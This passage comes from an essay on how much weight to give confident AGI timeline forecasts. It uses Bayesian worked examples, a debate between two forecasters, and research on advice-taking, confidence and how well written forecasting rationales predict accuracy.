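Finally, the forecaster may be repeating someone else's date, which adds no new evidence. Benson-Tilsen accepts in *Tools for deferring gracefully* that people must defer on most questions, because each would take months or years to study. But he warns that deference makes many people wrong at the same time and can make an open question look settled. The original forecast may also come with little argument. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* discusses a post in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's death as virtually certain and soon. The post had few substantial arguments, and the critique attributes its influence to readers' habit of giving weight to Yudkowsky's views. A reader can check for copying by asking forecasters when they last changed their date and who persuaded them.

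### A worked example

Suppose half of confident forecasters have a careful analysis. Those who have one publish it 60% of the time. Those who don't have one publish something that looks comparable 10% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how the inference works. If a forecaster is silent:

P(careful analysis | silence) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 31%

If a forecaster publishes no analysis, the chance that they did a careful one falls from 50% to 31%. But if the forecaster works at an AI company and, because of confidentiality, would publish a careful analysis only 20% of the time, the 0.4 in the formula becomes 0.8 and the chance falls only to 47%. The drop is smaller because most insiders would publish nothing whether or not they had done a careful analysis.

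The student from the previous section, who starts at 20% for AGI by 2030, can carry these results through to a final probability. The forecaster says 90%. If there is a careful analysis behind that number, the student keeps half of the forecaster's confidence and moves to 60%, as before. If there is none, the student stays at 20%. The final probability is the average of 60% and 20%, weighted by the chance of each case:

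| How often this forecaster would publish a careful analysis | Chance of a careful analysis, given silence | Student's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (someone who publishes nearly everything) | 10% | 24% |
| 60% (typical outsider) | 31% | 32% |
| 20% (company insider) | 47% | 39% |

The student would have been at 40% before noticing whether the forecaster had published anything. The lack of published analysis therefore reduces the influence of the outsider's forecast by eight percentage points and the insider's by about one. The reduction is largest when the forecaster usually publishes. If the AI Futures Project announced a new median with no model or explanation, readers should be more suspicious than if a company engineer did the same.

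The result depends heavily on how much weight a forecast deserves when there is no analysis behind it. If the student thinks an unexplained hunch from this person would justify moving from 20% to 30%, the final probabilities are 39% for the outsider and 44% for the insider. The lack of a published analysis then matters less, because the forecast is some evidence even if the forecaster has no analysis.

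The same reasoning applies to a confident sceptic. Suppose a student gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2060 and hears a sceptic put it at 10%. If the sceptic backed that figure with a careful analysis, the student would drop to 40%. If the sceptic is an outsider who has published no analysis, the student should drop only to 68%.

The student can learn more by asking the forecaster directly than by waiting for a publication. Suppose 90% of people with a careful analysis can give its main steps on request, and 40% of people without one can improvise something equally convincing. If the silent outsider can't give the steps, the chance that they have a careful analysis drops from 31% to 7%, and the student's estimate ends up at 23%. If the outsider can, that chance returns to 50% and the student's estimate returns to 40%.

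### The debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski

Benson-Tilsen had asked many confident forecasters for the main steps in their reasoning and seldom got an answer he could follow. His debate with Demski is a rare public record of what happens when someone keeps asking. Both men want companies to stop trying to build AGI, so neither was defending a commercial interest. Demski gave probabilities of 50% and 60% that AGI would arrive by about 2030, and Benson-Tilsen gave around 1% or lower.

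Benson-Tilsen began by writing out the argument he thought people with short timelines were making:

1. AI systems now perform many tasks that they couldn't perform before.
2. They may still do much worse on tasks that are truly new or creative.
3. Current research will soon produce systems that succeed on those tasks too, because of the trend in step 1.

Benson-Tilsen called Demski's argument an enthymeme, meaning an argument with an unstated premise. The first two steps don't show that success will spread from familiar tasks to new ones. Someone might believe that AI is already becoming more creative and will continue to do so, or that uncreative AI could help human researchers invent creative AI within a few years. These premises need different evidence, and Benson-Tilsen wanted to know which one Demski relied on.

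Demski first argued from the trend in language models' ability. By his rough comparison, GPT-1 wrote like an elementary school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. He argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, since these systems learn from human writing. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

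Demski next argued that companies had already changed their training methods twice to get past such limits. A model that only imitates text can do no better than the people who wrote it. Training on human ratings, which came with ChatGPT in 2022, raised the limit to what people can recognise as a better answer. In 2024 companies began training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so a model can in principle learn to solve problems that no human can. Demski expected further changes of this size.

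He also thought AI might not need much creativity to speed up its own development. He imagined a system that could combine every published idea about AI and turn any of them into working code. A professor's design that would take graduate students 30 years to build might then take a few weeks. Researchers could try all the neglected ideas and quickly learn which ones work. Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI could speed up research somewhat, but doubted that it would more than double the pace of the work that matters. He thought most researchers never have the kind of ideas that are missing, and that more spare time doesn't produce proportionally more of them.

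These exchanges reflected a disagreement about how much current AI is missing. Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas that nobody has yet. He argues that capable chatbots are weak evidence that researchers have found them, because the recent surge came from a huge stock of human text that companies have now largely used up. Demski compared progress to water rising quickly behind a dam. Benson-Tilsen answered that the rise came from a second dam upstream, which was now fully open.

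Demski gave many arguments, but he never derived 60% from them. Benson-Tilsen said that he would have disagreed with 15% too, but wouldn't have found it so strange. When Benson-Tilsen asked what Demski thought he saw, Demski objected to the question. He wrote that if two people squint at a distant object and one says it is a grain silo, the other should ask about its colour or where its top is. This is good advice for questioning someone whose judgement is partly tacit, because the answers to small questions may show where two people disagree even if neither can fully explain their view.

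Late in the debate, Demski tried to go through the next few years one step at a time. He concluded that AGI before 2030 would need either one or two more major changes in training, or enough progress from larger models before the money for them ran out in about 2028. He wasn't sure that either was plausible, and lowered his probability from 60% to about 30%. In log-odds, that moved him a quarter of the way to Benson-Tilsen's 1%.

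Demski had warned readers at the start that his timelines were "very influenced by whoever I have talked with most recently". After conversations with Benson-Tilsen his median was decades away, and after conversations with Kokotajlo it was less than ten years. He had joined the debate partly to find out whether he could defend his current view or would change it again. Few forecasters are this candid, and others may be influenced in the same way without noticing. An outsider who counted Demski and Kokotajlo as independent forecasters in mid-2025 would have counted part of Kokotajlo's judgement twice.

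The debate weakens the case for accepting an unexplained 60%, but it gives little support to 1%. Benson-Tilsen also left important reasons unstated. When Demski asked why he believed that language models wouldn't form new concepts as people do, he said he wouldn't give a full answer. His belief came largely from memories of thinking hard and of watching others do it, and he invited Demski to reflect on similar memories. A reader who discounts Demski's number because he didn't show how he reached it should discount Benson-Tilsen's for the same reason.

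### Who has to give reasons

Benson-Tilsen treats broad uncertainty as the default and expects anyone who departs from it to explain why. For example, suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gave a 20% chance that AGI would arrive by 2035, and that by 2025 they had raised it to 50%. Their odds have gone from 1:4 to 1:1. If they updated correctly, the evidence they saw in those five years must have been at least four times as likely if AGI arrives by 2035 as if it arrives later. It seems fair to ask them what that evidence was.

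Someone with short timelines can answer that they are only expecting a trend to continue. In 1995, a prediction that computer chips would stop improving needed more explanation than a prediction that they would keep improving at the usual rate. But that trend had a foreseeable physical limit, because a transistor can't be smaller than an atom. And a trend in test scores leads to AGI only if the tests measure what AGI requires, which Benson-Tilsen doubts.

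Benson-Tilsen had argued that computer chips don't become intelligent by chance, just as a pile of steel doesn't turn into a bridge by chance. Demski objected to this default starting point because, by the same standard, almost everything in the modern world was once extremely improbable. Before using it to predict AI, a person has to update it on the fact that they live a few centuries after an industrial revolution, among people who are trying hard to build AI. He also doubted that there is a single correct starting point. People can choose what to count as background and what to count as evidence, and may leave out the other side's reasons without noticing.

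Broad uncertainty about when AGI will arrive still implies probabilities for particular years. A distribution spread evenly over the next century puts 5% on the first five years. Someone who puts only 1% on those years is claiming to know that AGI is unlikely to come soon, and that claim needs its own support. Benson-Tilsen offered some support with his argument about missing ideas. He also named things that he thought language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years, including doing insightful science on their own and inventing many concepts that mathematicians find interesting.

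A civil servant drafting rules for 2030 has no agreed default like the presumption of innocence, which settles a court's verdict when the evidence is weak. Rules that ignore AGI are reasonable only if its arrival is unlikely enough, so leaving it out also relies on a forecast. It makes more sense to ask both sides to state a starting estimate and explain how far their evidence moves them from it than to excuse one side from explaining its forecast.

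### What the mathematical proofs of 2026 changed

Much of the debate was about whether AI could do novel intellectual work. In mid-2025 Demski conceded that the evidence looked poor. When he asked a language model to prove a new theorem, it usually produced a plausible proof with a basic logical error, and newer models made errors that were harder to find. He suspected that this was a fixable fault in training, because companies had rewarded models for giving an answer instead of admitting they had none.

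He was right that the weakness wasn't permanent. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the 1970s. The models could not have copied these proofs from a textbook, so people can no longer argue for long timelines by claiming that language models fail whenever a problem goes beyond their training examples.

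Benson-Tilsen's version of the argument is harder to refute. Before the autumn proofs, a commenter asked whether AI solutions to some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had changed his mind. He replied "Very little / hard to evaluate". He explained that proving something new is a broader category than inventing a concept that other mathematicians find interesting, and he regarded inventing such a concept as better evidence of general intelligence. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts from AI reasoning and building theories on them.

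Demski worried that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. It would be unfair to accuse Benson-Tilsen of that on this point, because he named the invention of concepts as a test in advance. But he also said that passing it might not be much of a step towards general intelligence, which makes it a weaker test. A forecaster who wants others to take a long timeline seriously should say beforehand how much a particular result would change their probability.

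The proofs also leave open whether AI can do AI research. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a company can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. Some AI research, such as making a program run faster, is similarly easy to check. But discovering a new way for machines to learn may take months of experiments with ambiguous results, so success at proofs is weaker evidence that AI can do it. If the missing ideas require this kind of research, AI could solve famous problems for years without finding them.

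How much the proofs should change someone's forecast therefore depends on what they think AGI requires and on what their forecast was before. Suppose two people agree that the proofs are ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2030 as if it won't, which is a generous estimate. Someone who had given AGI by 2030 a 30% chance should now give it 81%, while someone who had given it 1% should now give it 9%.

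### Leaders of AI companies

The heads of AI companies have seen models that the public hasn't, and they know what their researchers plan to try next. They also have a commercial interest in predicting early dates. Their forecasts may therefore be exaggerated, but they also draw on inside knowledge, as a carmaker's estimate of how fast cars will be in five years would. Readers who ignore the forecasts because of the commercial interest lose that information.

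The strength of a company leader's prediction as evidence depends on how much more likely the leader would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a leader whose internal evidence correctly pointed to AGI by 2030 would predict it 95% of the time, and a leader would make the same prediction 70% of the time even if AGI weren't coming by then. A student who starts out thinking AGI by 2030 is 20% likely should move only to 25% on hearing the prediction, but should drop to 4% if the leader declines to make it. Statements against a speaker's interest are rarer and more informative, so a reader should pay particular attention when a company leader pushes a date back.

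This discount applies even to honest leaders. People who believe AGI is near are more likely to start or join an AI company, so many of them held the belief before they saw any internal results. It helps to know whether a leader's forecast has changed since then, and in response to what. Someone who expected AGI by 2030 before joining and still expects it may have learned little inside the company about when AGI will arrive.

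The value of inside information also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. A company's leaders can learn a lot about the next year from a model they will release in six months, but much less about whether some unknown obstacle will hold up progress for a decade. Readers can also check the leaders' forecasts against their record on dated predictions and against the views of people with similar access and less to gain, such as former employees and outside evaluators. METR's report on Anthropic is useful because it provides an outside evaluator's view.

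Confidentiality and commercial interest need separate corrections, because confidentiality makes silence only a weak sign that the analysis is missing, while commercial interest lowers the value of the forecast even if the analysis exists. In the worked example, a careful analysis behind a 90% forecast brought the student to 60%. The student might halve the odds because a company leader has a commercial interest, which gives 43%. With a 47% chance that the silent leader has a careful analysis, the final probability is 31%, almost the same as the 32% for a silent outsider with nothing to sell. If the student thinks unreleased results justify keeping 70% of the leader's confidence instead of half, the final probability rises to 39%.

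## Experiments on how people respond to confident advice

The student in the worked examples uses a formula to adjust for a forecaster's confidence, but most people adjust intuitively. Psychologists have run many experiments to measure how much people change their answers after learning someone else's.

### Measuring the influence of advice

In the standard design, a participant called the judge makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer, often with a bonus for accuracy. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the adviser's answer that the judge moves:

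weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked participants when the Suez Canal opened. If a judge says 1905, the adviser says 1830, and the judge settles on 1885, the judge has moved 20 of a possible 75 years, a weight of 0.27. A student whose median for AGI is 2045, and who moves to 2041 after hearing a forecast of 2030, gives that forecast the same weight.

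The average weight on advice in Yaniv's first study was also 0.27. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, with advice taken from other students' answers. On average, 28 of the 30 gave the advice less than half the weight. They would probably have done better to weight both estimates equally, because the errors of two similar people partly cancel. The canal opened in 1869, so the judge who settled on 1885 is wrong by 16 years, while the average of the two estimates is wrong by less than two years.

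In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) use the term "egocentric discounting" for people's tendency to give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that participants moved 39% of the way towards the advice. The true average may be lower, because the data showed signs of publication bias. Participants moved 48% of the way when the adviser's description suggested good advice, and 32% when it suggested poor advice.

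Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own estimate but can't see the adviser's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* mentions another possibility, that people start from their own number and stop adjusting too soon. If Yaniv is right, readers will tend to discount a forecast when the forecaster publishes only a date, whether or not there is a good analysis behind it.

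Yaniv also found that participants gave less weight to advice that was further from their own estimate. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 may therefore move proportionally less towards a forecast of 2030 than towards one of 2050. Discounting a forecast because it is far from one's own can be sensible, as with Elga's forecaster who predicts a rain of eggplants. But a reader who does this with every such forecast will learn mainly from people who already nearly agree with them.

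Bailey and colleagues found that, when the adviser's description gave no hint of quality, participants moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. Predicting the date of AGI is more like predicting a stock price than answering a history question, so people may defer on it more than Yaniv's students did.

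People can keep discounting advice even when they know a lot about the adviser. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and confidence. Participants completed 54 trials with each adviser and saw the right answer after every trial. They learned to rely more on some advisers than on others, but still gave too much weight to their own judgement. This continued even when they were told how good they and the adviser were, and they gave up the most accuracy with the best advisers.

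### The preference for confident advisers

Confidence increases an adviser's influence. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the advice was right, and the other was overconfident.

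*WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (Wake Forest University, 2001) describes experiments in which students assessed financial advisers. The advisers judged 24 stocks and were right about the same number of them, yet two thirds of the students would have hired the overconfident one. Students also thought this adviser knew more. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence affected how many correct predictions students thought the advisers had made.

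A made-up example shows why this preference is a mistake. Suppose both advisers call the direction correctly for 16 of the 24 stocks, but one states 67% confidence each time and the other 95%. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The first adviser scores 0.22 and the second 0.30. The overconfident adviser looks better on each correct call, so a client who remembers mainly those calls will miss the larger penalty for the eight wrong ones.

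Price and Stone used the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of reading confidence as a sign of knowledge. It works well enough when confident people do know more. In experiments that Janet Sniezek and Lyn Van Swol published in 2001, advisers chose their own level of confidence and earned a reward when the judge got the answer right. Judges found confident advisers more persuasive, which was reasonable because those advisers also tended to be more accurate. According to *Trust is a two way street*, Sniezek and Van Swol also found that judges who trusted their adviser took more of the advice and felt surer of their answers afterwards.

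Many advisers earn more when people follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) studied this situation by having advisers sell their advice. The advisers were overconfident, and this helped them find buyers. They were more overconfident when they competed for customers than when the experimenters paired each adviser with one customer.

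People who forecast AI timelines compete for readers, podcast invitations and funding, so some of them may express more certainty than they feel. Even if none of them exaggerate, audiences may hear more from those who happen to be surest than from others with the same evidence. This applies as much to someone certain that AI is overhyped as to someone certain that AGI will arrive in 2028.

The advantage of confidence has limits. Psychiatric News reported a study in which mock jurors rated expert witnesses with medium confidence most credible, followed by those with high confidence and then those with low confidence. *The better part of not knowing*, a 2016 paper by Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues, found that people prefer a confident speaker when the answer is knowable, but may prefer one who admits ignorance when it isn't. Listeners who think nobody can know the date of AGI may therefore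 rate a confident forecaster lower, while those who think insiders can know it may rate the forecaster higher.

### When a confident adviser turns out to be wrong

Confidence can also damage an adviser's reputation once listeners discover a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested this with courtroom testimony. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes how 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript, in which a witness was either certain or unsure and either did or did not make an error about the time of a theft. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one.

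A second experiment had 103 participants compare two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants first preferred the confident witness, then switched after learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day. In a follow-up published in 2008, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well a particular speaker's confidence matches their accuracy.

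In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) investigated what happens when that evidence is missing. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, then received advice from someone they were told had seen a full-body picture. This gave them reason to think the adviser was better informed, as many readers have with an employee of an AI company. Confident advisers were about 95% sure that the weight fell in a particular ten-pound range, and hesitant ones were about 30% sure. The experimenters varied confidence and accuracy independently, so confident advisers were no more likely to be right.

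In the first study, 184 people learned the correct weight after each of the first five photographs. For the next five, they moved their own estimates 84% of the way to the answers of advisers who had been right so far, and still moved 54% of the way to those of advisers who had been wrong every time. The advisers' earlier confidence made no significant difference to how far people moved, but it did affect credibility ratings, which were lowest for advisers who had been confident and wrong.

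The second study divided 377 people into three groups. One received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, another received none, and the third could buy it with a lottery ticket for the study's cash prize. Without feedback, participants moved 93% of the way towards confident advisers and 60% towards hesitant ones, while accuracy had no effect because they couldn't detect it. In the group that could buy feedback, the figures were 77% and 54%.

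| Feedback on accuracy | Weight given to confident advisers | Weight given to hesitant advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Participants who heard from a hesitant adviser were also more likely to check, with 53% buying feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those who heard from a confident one. Among participants who never bought feedback, confident advisers had about twice the influence of hesitant ones (0.83 against 0.42), while among buyers the adviser's confidence made no difference. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

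The participants without feedback had good reason to trust confident advisers. They had been told that the adviser had better information, and a person who is 95% sure usually knows more than one who is 30% sure. They had no way to learn that the experimenters had broken this link between confidence and knowledge. Checking confident advisers less was the more avoidable mistake, since an adviser who sways people more can also do more harm by being wrong.

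### Advice that comes with reasons

If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, showing them the reasons should help. A comment in Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* cites work by the psychologist Julia Minson as showing that pairs combine their opinions very well when they can exchange reasons. In a conversation, each person can ask about the weak points of the other's argument, as Benson-Tilsen did with Demski, but a reader of a published forecast usually can't.

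The quality of a speaker's evidence affects credibility even after listeners know whether the speaker was right. In *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023), participants read the testimony of two witnesses to a car accident who both identified the same passenger, one with confidence and one without. They chose which witness to believe after reading the testimony, again after learning whether the identification was correct, and again after learning how good the evidence for it had been.

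In the first experiment, with 108 people, both witnesses were wrong but had a good excuse, because the passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver. In the second, with 109 people, both were right only by luck, because camera footage showed that the passenger had been facing away from them the whole time. The table gives the share of participants who believed the confident witness over the hesitant one.

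| What participants knew | Wrong, with strong evidence | Right, with weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The testimony only | 63% | 65% |
| Also whether it was correct | 22% | 74% |
| Also how good the evidence was | 63% | 49% |

Evidence almost eliminated the effect of accuracy. The confident witness who had been wrong regained the believers they had lost, although their credibility rating remained slightly below its starting level. The confident witness who had been right ended with a lower rating than the hesitant one.

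Listeners can make these corrections for a timeline forecast only if they know the forecaster's evidence. If AGI arrives in 2027, some people who predicted that year will have had good reasons, while others will have copied the date from a friend and had weak evidence, like the witness who saw only the back of a head. If it doesn't arrive, a forecaster who published an argument can point to the step that failed, and readers can judge whether that step was reasonable. A forecaster who published only a date can invent an excuse afterwards. The AI Futures Project made its November forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it could fairly cite one if its dates prove too early.

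Arguments about AI are usually harder to understand than the identical twin or the camera footage. Experiments on harder material suggest that people recognise good reasons under some conditions and respond to padding under others. In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a compulsory final exam, and made the arguments either strong or weak. Students who didn't expect the exam to affect them were swayed by the number of arguments, while students who expected it to affect them paid more attention to the arguments' quality.

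Even motivated people may lack the knowledge to see what is irrelevant. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings, some sound and others that merely restated the finding. People without training in neuroscience could tell the two apart, but they found the bad explanations much more satisfying when the experimenters added irrelevant remarks about the brain. The remarks did not have this effect on neuroscientists.

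In a 2025 study of answers from language models, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident that an answer was correct, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

A civil servant with a strong interest in the date of AGI may therefore read a long forecast carefully and still be unable to tell which parts of it matter. A detailed model of chip production could support a forecast, or could have as little bearing on it as the remarks about the brain had on the psychology. The civil servant could ask the forecaster how much the median would change without that part of the model. If the answer is "hardly at all", its length and detail are no reason to trust the date. (Whether forecasters who write better reasons are also more accurate is a separate question.)

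### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

People who read AGI forecasts are much like Sah and colleagues' participants who got no feedback, except that they go without it for years instead of a few minutes. A confident forecaster can therefore keep the advantage of confidence for a long time.

The effect is unlikely to be as large for AI forecasts as it was in these experiments. Most participants were students who had one or two advisers and no stake in the answer beyond a small prize. Readers of AI forecasts often already have firm opinions, can find critics of any forecaster, and may know that a company leader has something to sell. If the student with a median of 2045 gave a forecast of 2030 a weight of 0.93, the new median would be 2031, and few people change their minds that much after hearing one stranger. A weight of 0.60 would give 2036. Even if the real gap between a confident and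 a hesitant forecaster were a third of that five-year difference, it would move the student's median by more than a year for no good reason.

Discounting and the confidence heuristic don't cancel out, because a reader may give all forecasters too little weight and still give the surest ones too large a share of it. Someone who hears four hesitant forecasters and one certain one could stay close to their own first guess, yet make most of their small adjustment because of the certain one. Being more sceptical of everyone would shrink that adjustment but still leave the certain forecaster with too much of the influence.

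Some forecasters will also get feedback sooner than others. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2028 will be proved wrong in 2029 if it hasn't. A forecast that AGI won't arrive before 2060 could be proved wrong in any year before then, but can't be proved right until 2060. If AGI is far away, the public will see confident early forecasts fail repeatedly, while equally overconfident late forecasters keep their credibility. If AGI is near, the late forecasters will keep their credibility until around the time it arrives.

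A moderate probability is harder to check than a certain one. For example, neither outcome would disprove the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range for white-collar automation before 2028. Witnesses who were sure of a fact lost credibility after a single mistake, but nobody can measure the calibration of a forecaster who says 50% until many of their forecasts have resolved.

Checking a forecaster's shorter-range predictions takes some effort, just as the feedback cost a lottery ticket, and people may be least willing to check the forecasters who sound most certain. The student can avoid this by deciding to check every forecaster on the list, including those who already seem convincing.

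## Whether better written reasoning goes with better forecasts

A reader who gives more weight to well-argued forecasts assumes that people who argue well also forecast well. Forecasting tournaments can test this assumption, because participants give probabilities and often explain them in writing, and the outcomes later become known.

### Scoring a forecast

Much of the evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, collected 424,764 written rationales on 498 questions about politics, economics and security. In December 2013, for example, one participant gave a 2% chance that six-country talks with North Korea would resume before the end of the year. The participant wrote that time was running out and Kim Jong Un had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons.

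The talks did not resume, so the participant's 2% forecast earned a Brier score of (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004, where 0 is perfect. If the other participants' median forecast was 10%, it scored 0.01, which is 0.0096 worse. If the talks had resumed, the participant would have scored 0.96 and the median forecast 0.81, making the participant's score worse by 0.15. Researchers compare forecasts on the same question because people could otherwise get good scores by choosing easy questions.

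A single score reveals little about skill, since someone who is right to give an event a 10% chance will still look foolish one time in ten. Averaging over many questions removes most of this luck. Signs of good judgement therefore usually correlate more strongly with a person's average accuracy than with the accuracy of one forecast. (A correlation of 0 means that two things have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together.)

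### What accurate forecasters write

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying how experts' thinking relates to their accuracy. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported on the predictions of 284 experts over about two decades. He used the term "hedgehogs" for experts who explained the world through one big idea and "foxes" for those who drew on many. The foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-range forecasts in their own speciality.

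Tetlock's finding about hedgehogs is a reason to discount a forecast that rests on a single idea, even if the argument is clear and well organised. For example, a forecaster might get an early date for AGI from the growth of computing power alone, or rule out an early date because new technologies have always spread slowly.

In a 2022 journal article, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues looked for similar differences in tournament rationales. They concentrated on two habits. The first was using a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often something happens. When a 2019 tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile within about three months, one participant speculated that Kim seeks attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had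 been in 2017, which gives at least a rough frequency.

The second habit was dialectical complexity, which means weighing considerations that support different conclusions, often using many "howevers". The researchers contrasted this with elaborative complexity, where a writer gives many reasons for the same conclusion and uses more "moreovers".

Among 485 paid online workers who wrote 27,507 rationales, average accuracy correlated at 0.20 with dialectical complexity and 0.18 with the use of comparison classes. The correlation with elaborative complexity was 0.11, no better than the 0.12 for word count. In Good Judgment Project data, the correlations were 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity. The software identified comparison classes by words such as "year", "average" and "last", so a badly chosen comparison could still count. Even so, its measure predicted accuracy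 better than forecasters' own reports of whether they had used a comparison class (0.33 against 0.15).

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), Zong, Ritter and Hovy tried to identify skilled forecasters from their writing alone. They used 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. The 500 most accurate people wrote longer justifications than the 500 least accurate, averaging 69 words against 47. The more accurate group also expressed more uncertainty, quoted outside sources more often, used less emotional language and referred more to the past.

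A language model given all of a person's justifications could tell the top 200 forecasters from the bottom 200 with 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 65% for the top 1,000 and bottom 1,000, because many of those people were close to average.

The same study tested how much one justification could tell a reader about a forecaster's accuracy. After training on other people's writing, the program ranked forecasters by their earliest justification, and 70% of its top 50 were in the more accurate half. When the researchers ranked people by the score of that first forecast instead, the figure was 64%. Writing was therefore a slightly better guide than a track record of only one question.

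### A language model as the judge

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, the most thorough test so far, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to grade 55,463 rationales from the Good Judgment Project. They registered their main analysis in March 2025, before running it. They kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words.

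The model scored each rationale 0, 1 or 2 on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as confirmation bias, statistical reasoning and attention to a question's exact terms. The researchers had predicted whether each pattern would go with better or worse accuracy. They then used a statistical procedure to combine the 60 scores into one, and tested the combined score on rationales that the procedure had not used.

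The score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts. Across a season, a person's average score had a correlation of 0.51 with their average accuracy. For older text-analysis methods, including the measures from Karvetski and colleagues' earlier study, the correlations were 0.06 for single forecasts and 0.39 for season averages.

Several patterns in the rationales went with less accurate forecasts, including extreme confidence, oversimplification and analysing a case without looking at past ones. Concrete facts and attention to timing were among the patterns that went with more accurate forecasts. Most people explained what might cause an event, but few calculated how often such events happen. GPT-4o classified 77% of rationales as using causal reasoning and 19% as using statistical reasoning.

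The score was much more useful for identifying bad forecasts than excellent ones. When the researchers sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by score, the bottom group did worse than the crowd by an average of 0.13 Brier points and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Accuracy improved little above that. A reader could use a score like this to set aside the worst arguments, but it would help little in choosing between two good ones.

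GPT-4o was also given each rationale's probability. The strongest positive sign was agreement between the rationale and the probability, as when someone who describes an event as unlikely also gives it a low number. Part of the score therefore measures whether the number was sensible, and that part can't be scored for a rationale without a number. Written reasons are also an imperfect record of thought, because people leave out judgement they can't put into words and sometimes invent a justification after choosing a number.

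GPT-4o's training data may also have included the outcomes of the questions from 2011 to 2015. Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the same scoring to 42,809 rationales from a newer experiment, whose questions resolved in summer 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlations were nearly as high, at 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters.

### What human readers reward

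Most readers judge an argument without a language model to score it. In the tournament's final season, other forecasters rated how useful 5,190 of these rationales were, without seeing the probabilities. Their average ratings correlated only 0.07 with forecast accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the language-model score on the same rationales.

These raters favored many of the features that go with accuracy, including concrete facts, but gave too much credit for length. A measure of length correlated at 0.62 with their ratings and almost not at all with a forecast's accuracy. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast, but it barely affected the ratings once the researchers controlled for other features. The raters also disagreed a good deal, even though they were experienced forecasters using the same guidelines.

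Readers did better in the 2025 data, where they rated how helpful each rationale was for revising their own forecast. The table shows both sets of results. It also converts each correlation into a rough chance that, of two forecasts or forecasters picked at random, the one with the higher rating is more accurate. (The conversion is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which assumes that both quantities follow bell curves.)

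| Who judged the rationales | Single forecast: correlation | Chance of picking the better one | Forecaster's average: correlation | Chance of picking the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 2011–15 tournament | 0.19 | 56% | 0.51 | 67% |
| Language model, 2025 experiment | 0.16 | 55% | 0.46 | 65% |
| Human readers, 2011–15 tournament | 0.07 | 52% | 0.40 | 63% |
| Human readers, 2025 experiment | 0.19 | 56% | 0.33 | 61% |

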